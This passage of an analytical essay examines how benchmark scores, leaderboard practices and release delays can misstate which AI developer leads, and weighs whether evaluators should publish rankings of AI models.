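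Safeguards can change a score too. Claude Fable 5 routes some sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers toward Fable 5's score. If Opus 4.8 scored 20 percentage points lower on those tasks than Fable 5 would have, the overall score would fall by 1.6 percentage points, which could decide a close comparison. The blended score is the right one for customers, but it understates what Anthropic can do with the model internally.

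### Testing many versions and publishing one

Chatbot Arena turns visitors' votes into ratings. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their direct comparisons, and one rated 100 points above should win 64%. Small rating differences therefore barely help predict which model will win a given comparison, but they can move a model up several places in the ranking when many models have similar ratings.

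*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers privately tested many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and could choose which to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

Suppose a developer privately tests 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each one's rating up or down by a typical 10 points. The top-rated version will look about 20 points better than it is. This bias disappears if the site rates that version again using only new votes. But if some versions really are better at pleasing visitors, the developer keeps an advantage over a company that tested only one.

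The site's operators replied that the paper contained errors, that they had disclosed their policy on private testing in 2024, and that any developer could submit more versions. They also saw no point in publishing scores for models that nobody else could use. Equal access would resolve the complaint about fairness between companies, but it wouldn't make the ratings a better measure of capability if developers used them to find the most likeable version.

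In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation took second place on the site, but the publicly released version later ranked about 32nd. The released version scored 133.0 on Epoch AI's index when the best model scored 144.6, a gap of about ten months at the current rate of progress.

### Who led in November 2026?

By November the three leading American developers all had newer models, and each came first in at least one comparison. In the table, the Artificial Analysis result comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, the GDPx result from *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), and the rest from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

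| Comparison | First | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon |
| GDPx, work in 11 fields | GPT-6.2 Astra | Weak at software engineering |
| FrontierSWE v2, coding | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% |
| AutomationBench, business tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9% | Claude Fable 5.2, 51.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific research | Claude Mythos 5.2, 74.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 68.1% |

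The last three rows compare Anthropic's new models with GPT-6 Astra rather than the later GPT-6.2 Astra, so they may overstate Anthropic's position. GDPx results also depend on a judgement about which work matters, and a different judgement could change which model ranks first. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design and AI research, and left out others, such as government and real estate.

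Coming first in a comparison also doesn't show that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Why a company might hide a breakthrough

Public comparisons can include only what companies let others test, and companies have reasons to hide some progress and publicize the rest. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, studied firms that can develop a product with an existing technology or first look for a faster one. They found that when the reward for winning is high enough, firms conceal finding the faster technology, which slows innovation.

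A simplified example shows why. Suppose one of two firms has found a tool that lets it finish the product at a hazard rate of 1 per year, compared with 0.2 using the old method. Its rival could search for the same tool and would find it at a hazard rate of 0.4. If the rival thinks neither firm has the tool, it should search. But because the first firm has it, the rival has only a 14% chance of winning if it searches, compared with 17% if it uses the old method. By concealing the tool, the first firm keeps its rival searching, which lowers the rival's chance of winning.

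The firm could instead license the tool to its rival. That would cut the average wait for the product from ten months to six and save both firms money. But offering a licence reveals the discovery, and a rival that knows about it will switch to the better plan if it gets no deal, so it can hold out for better terms. If both firms have the same running costs and the discoverer sets the price, concealment pays once the prize is worth more than 29 times one firm's yearly costs. (This assumes that the rival suspects nothing. A careful rival would grow suspicious as time passed.)

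### Why a company might reveal one

Other firms disclose results to discourage or delay a rival. Gill (2008), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, showed that a leader may reveal its findings to signal its commitment to the project, hoping that the follower will quit. But the follower may learn something useful from the disclosure and stay in the race.

In the two-step race described earlier, the leader's position is worth 0.53. It would be worth 0.64 if the follower quit, but only 0.30 if the follower used the disclosed result to draw level. If the leader had to disclose its whole result, it should therefore do so only if the follower's chance of quitting is above about two-thirds. A benchmark score reveals much less about how to catch up, so publishing one is a less risky way to discourage a rival.

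Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, considered another motive for publishing, which is to prolong the race. An inventor can get a patent only for something that improves on existing public knowledge, so a firm that publishes its findings forces its rival to go further to get one. This should appeal most to a firm whose rival is about to finish. AI companies compete for customers more than for patents, but a follower that publishes its methods or gives away a model can also reduce the value of a leader's advantage.

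An impressive score is not a reliable sign that a company is winning, because the company may have published it to make its rivals think they have lost.

### How far ahead are unreleased models?

Companies rarely say when they start using a model internally, so most of the evidence shows only the minimum time between having a working model and releasing it. The GPT-4 date in the table is from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), and the 2026 events are from Reuters and AFP.

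| Model | Earliest public evidence that it existed | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3 | OpenAI showed test results on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Nearly 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI warned about its cyber capabilities on 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had tested it internally by late September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the release planned for October | Not released as planned |

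These are all OpenAI models and aren't a representative sample. The o3 that OpenAI released also differed from the version it showed in December, so the early test results didn't describe the eventual product. Still, intervals of about one to seven months are long compared with a published lead of seven weeks.

Published scores can put two companies in the wrong order if one waits longer than the other to release its models. Suppose the company with a two-point lead releases its models after one month, its rival waits four months, and both improve by 14 points a year. The rival's three extra months of unreleased progress are worth 3.5 points, so it is actually ahead by 1.5 points. If both waited equally long, the published order would be right, however much unreleased progress they had.

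Some outside groups test AI models before release. The AI Security Institute, METR and a company called Frontier Design did so with Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times. But independent testers couldn't evaluate Claude Mythos 5 when Anthropic kept it from the public.

Anthropic also has its own version of Epoch AI's index, according to an online summary titled *Epoch AI*. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the public index. Anthropic can therefore compare its own unreleased models with its rivals' public ones, but like outsiders, it has to guess what those rivals have not released.

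## Should forecasters and evaluators publish who is ahead?

Publishing a comparison of AI models that anyone can already test is usually worthwhile, because the leading developers can work out most of it for themselves while governments and the public can't. The case for publishing comparisons of unreleased models is weaker, because a leader might learn from one that a rival it thought was far behind has nearly caught up.

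Much of the debate has been about publishing what AI systems can do, rather than who is ahead. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that METR, then called ARC Evals, should share more about the AI agents it tested, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In the discussion of his essay, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he noted that people might agree because they favour sharing information about capabilities in general, or because they welcome some of the improvements in agents that would follow. Neither reason shows that it is useful to know which company is first. But it is hard to publish capabilities without also publishing an order, because anyone who sees two companies' scores on the same test can rank them.

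### The case against publishing

A comparison makes an AI race more dangerous only if it is news to someone who responds by working harder or taking fewer precautions. The outcome must also be worse than if everyone had acted on what they already believed.

The leading developers often already know how their models compare, since they can test each other's released models. They are more likely to learn something from a published comparison if it covers unreleased models, or if it combines scattered facts into an estimate that a rival is four months behind rather than twelve. Ministers and investors, who can pressure developers, may also learn something from it.

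One participant in the discussion of Christiano's essay thought the main question was what people would have done anyway. They warned that this gets harder to judge when companies act on their expectations of each other, since each might build a risky system only because it expects the others to. A forecast that a rival is about to build something could create that expectation even if it reveals no secrets.

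Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to think announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he wrote that he now expects them to race about as hard as they can either way. (AGI here means AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.) He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American companies were doing even if the American public did not.

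If Kokotajlo is right, publication can't raise effort much. The response to DeepSeek-R1 is consistent with this, since R1 was much bigger news than an ordinary ranking but had little visible effect on American spending. His argument is less reassuring about safety, because a company that is already working as hard as it can could still take fewer precautions, for example by moving staff from safety testing to the next release. There is no good evidence on whether a published comparison has ever changed how careful an AI company was, and outsiders would rarely see such a change.

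People form beliefs about who is ahead even without a published comparison, and those beliefs can do more harm than the truth. During the missile gap, American officials feared a Soviet missile force that barely existed. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a competitor that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which makes the race riskier than if it knew the truth. Publishing an accurate comparison would help in that case. It would do the most harm if the leader was taking its time because it wrongly believed it was far ahead.

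### The case for publishing

Some alarms about rivals are false, and an evaluator can correct them. British and American government testers corrected one when headlines suggested that Kimi K3 had erased the American lead. Corrections work best when they come early. The American missile build-up continued after the supposed missile gap with the Soviet Union proved false, partly because officials had other reasons for it by then.

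Comparisons can also inform policy. METR publishes its research to help the public, governments and companies make informed decisions, and argues that the world needs early warnings backed by evidence. But many of these decisions hardly depend on who is ahead. For example, a government deciding whether to restrict a model that can break into computer networks needs to know how well the model can do this, not where its developer ranks.

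Relative standing matters much more when someone proposes to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools pacing would require. One obstacle is that each company may expect that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

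How soon the rival would catch up depends on the gap. If a leader works at half speed while its rival continues at full speed, the leader loses half a month of its lead every month. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that American models led DeepSeek's by about eight months, a lead that would last 16 months at that rate. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in September was seven weeks, which would last 14 weeks. A government that knew these figures could see that if the leading American company slowed down alone, it would soon lose first place at home, but if all American companies slowed down, China could take much longer to catch up.

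The estimates are too uncertain for precise planning. Epoch AI found that the national gap had ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, which would allow a slowdown of eight to 28 months. Few governments would want to use up the whole lead, and a rival that copied the leader's work could catch up sooner. The rival could also use the estimate to work out how long it needed to keep going.

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including Doctorow and Horowitz, who warned that government intervention could mainly protect companies already in the market. A ranking is useful to these critics too, because it shows which companies would stay ahead if all of them had to move at the same pace.

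Published comparisons also make it easier to hold companies to account. When a company says it must hurry because a rival is right behind it, outsiders can check that claim. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues more broadly for giving outsiders enough information to tell whether companies are truthful about safety. One reader replied that this is hard to do without leaking sensitive information to other companies or hostile states. Comparing released models reveals much less sensitive information than describing how a company trains them.

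Finally, secrecy favours insiders. Employees, large investors and some officials know more than the public about who is ahead, and can use that knowledge to trade shares or influence policy. The AI Futures Project argues that training AGI in secret would concentrate power and make it easier to lose control of AI. But a public ranking would reduce the insiders' advantage only slightly, because that advantage comes mostly from knowing about work that companies haven't released.

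### An illustrative decision

The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers are equally likely to be close together or far apart, and neither knows which. If they learn that they are close, they cut corners and the risk of disaster is 60%. If they learn that they are far apart, the risk is 10%. An evaluator that always publishes the gap therefore produces an average risk of

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

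Publishing who is ahead helps only if the risk would have been above 35% if developers didn't know who was ahead. It would lower a 45% risk to 35%, but it would also raise a 25% risk to 35%.

Nobody can directly measure how much risk developers take when they don't know how far apart they are, but it should be higher if they assume the worst. A developer that assumes its rival is right behind it will take almost as many risks as if it knew the gap was small. Publishing the gap would then add little risk, and could reassure the developer if the gap turned out to be large. But publishing would make no difference if developers would race just as recklessly after learning that they were far apart.

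The table shows how mistakes and other readers change the average. In each row, publishing helps only if the risk without it would exceed the figure in the last column.

| What happens when the evaluator publishes | Risk if the gap is small | Risk if the gap is large | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers learn the true gap | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| The evaluator mistakes 30% of large gaps for small ones | 60% | 25% | 42.5% |
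| A government requires safety tests when the gap is small | 45% | 10% | 27.5% |
| Investors rush to fund the follower when the gap is large | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| The government and the investors both react | 45% | 30% | 37.5% |

The second row assumes that developers believe the evaluator and that the risk depends on their beliefs. Such mistakes are plausible when a test has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between the leading developers.

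If the evaluator instead mistook 30% of small gaps for large ones, the average risk would fall to 27.5%. An evaluator might therefore be tempted to play down findings that a gap is small, but developers would stop trusting it once they noticed. METR (2025) described a similar temptation after finding that AI tools had slowed down experienced programmers. It suspected the result might not apply to other kinds of work or to later models and considered giving it less prominence, but put the slowdown in the title of its main chart. It reasoned that choosing what readers should conclude works only if the researchers' own views are right.

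Leaks make publishing less important without changing whether it helps. Suppose there is an 80% chance that both developers would learn the gap anyway, and that the risk is 45% if they don't. Without publication, the average risk is

0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 45% = 37%

Publishing now lowers the risk by only two points instead of ten.

If the developers are certain to know the gap already, publishing affects the risk only through how everyone else reacts. With the numbers in the table, publishing lowers the risk from 35% to 27.5% if only the government reacts, and raises it to 45% if only the investors do. Comparisons of released models are probably closest to this case. An evaluator considering such a comparison should therefore think less about how the leading developers will react and more about who will fund, regulate or subsidise them after reading it.

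Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state may also attack a rival if it expects the rival's new technology to shift the balance of power. They describe a model by Bas and Coe (2016) in which an estimate of how soon a rival will finish arming predicts preventive war better than the fact that it is arming. By that reasoning, a forecast that a country is a year away from a decisive AI system could be more likely to provoke an attack than a ranking that puts that country first.

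But visible progress can also help governments restrain each other. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals by Hendrycks and colleagues and by the AI Futures Project in which the threat of sabotaging or destroying data centres keeps the United States and China to an agreement. Such a threat works only if each country can tell when the other has broken the agreement.

### What evaluators and forecasters do

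METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) allows staff to say that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomy tasks. Except in official communications, staff should avoid sweeping claims that a particular company has nothing close to some capability, or that no company has anything close to it.

In the race models, saying "nothing close" matters more than saying who is ahead, because it also tells people that the gap is large. But METR's stated reason for avoiding such sweeping remarks is confidentiality, since its staff sometimes test unreleased models and a remark could reveal what they have seen. Only the researchers evaluating such a model can see what it produces, and everyone at METR refers to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns staff not to confirm that they lack access to a model, and to be careful about forecasting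 on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge.

Neither METR's account of these rules nor its 2025 article on communicating results discusses whether comparisons make rivals race harder. The article is mainly about accuracy. METR found that many readers took its time-horizon trend to apply to all tasks, when the evidence came from software tasks that a computer could score. It tries to write the most accurate summary it can at every length, down to a single sentence, because others will write the short version if it doesn't. Anyone who publishes a ranking with careful margins of error should expect the same problem, because a headline naming the winner has no room for them.

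The AI Futures Project wants to go much further than publishing scores. In its Plan A, the United States and China regulate advanced AI together and let each other see all the research. Everyone could see almost anything that one AI researcher could see, such as training code. This would close gaps as well as reveal them, because followers could copy the leader's methods.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR supports the idea but acknowledges that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

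CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already publish capability gaps in months, the kind of figure that matters in the race models. Comparing countries is part of CAISI's job. Epoch AI publishes scores for named models as well as the gap between countries.

An evaluator that needs a company's cooperation also has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research, which also tests AI systems, generally charges clients a market rate. Under *Our norms*, it refuses payment that depends on the result and bars staff from evaluating organisations in which they have a financial interest. These rules reduce the incentive to flatter a company, but a company could still withdraw access after a bad result.

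### What should they publish?

The choice isn't only between a full ranking and silence.

| Option | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking with scores | Anyone can check claims about who leads | It reveals small gaps and gives developers a score to aim for |
| Danger thresholds without ranks | Governments learn when a model needs stronger safeguards | They don't learn how long a leader could afford to slow down |
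| A range, such as three to nine months | Readers are less likely to treat a guess as exact | A narrow range can still cause alarm, and a wide one is little use for planning |
| Delayed publication | Rivals get less useful news | Governments get old news too, and corrections come late |
| Confidential reports to governments | Officials can act without the evaluator alerting rivals | The public can't check the reports, and the officials may want to race |
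| Silence | The evaluator adds nothing to the pressure | Rumours and companies' own claims go unanswered |

A full ranking is safest when many different tests support it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Solving one more of those tasks would raise a model's success rate in that range by seven percentage points. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could have trained for them, perhaps without meaning to.

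Danger thresholds fit the way companies already write their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to stop developing a model if it gains a worrying capability before suitable safeguards are in place. A test result can trigger such a commitment regardless of who is ahead. But these commitments rely on accurate evaluations, as Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, noted. Some errors affect thresholds more than rankings. If a test underestimates every model by the same amount, the ranking will still be right, but a dangerous model may appear safe.

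Reporting results as thresholds doesn't completely conceal who is ahead either. If an evaluator names the first company to cross a threshold, everyone learns who is ahead in at least that respect. If it announces only that some company has crossed, the companies behind still learn that the capability is possible, which might encourage those that had doubted it.

Delay does the most harm when the lead is short. If two companies are seven weeks apart, a report that comes out three months late may describe an order that has already changed. Delay could also undermine an agreement to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company has more to gain from cheating the longer its rivals take to see it. If an evaluator were the only outside source of information about unreleased models, waiting to publish would give a cheating company more time before its rivals found out. For ordinary releases,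 evaluators can avoid most of the delay by testing early. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched it.

Confidential reporting has some support from the companies themselves. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, discusses commitments that sixteen companies signed. The companies promised to be open with the public about how they handle risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal trade secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agreed to give trusted actors, including their home governments, more detail than they can publish. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* likewise calls for developers to disclose more about unreleased models, while acknowledging that transparency can conflict with security.

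But if officials in the home government see themselves as racing another country, a private warning that the other country's companies are close behind could lead them to demand more speed. Confidentiality also makes the evidence harder to check. Cotra writes that for months, while METR was preparing a report on the risks at several AI companies, only a small group at METR could discuss all the information. After the companies removed what they wanted to keep private, METR could consult more people, who raised many new points.

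The options work best together. For released models, an evaluator can publish scores promptly, with a margin of error for the gap between models. For unreleased models, it can say publicly whether they have crossed a danger threshold and give governments the details in private. This would still reveal some small gaps, but not the ones rivals are least likely to know about.

The evaluator should also decide what it will publish before it sees the results. Suppose the evaluator in the example above manages to measure the gap only half the time and publishes only large gaps. When it publishes nothing, either it has no result or the gap is small, so developers should raise their estimated probability of being close from one-half to two-thirds.
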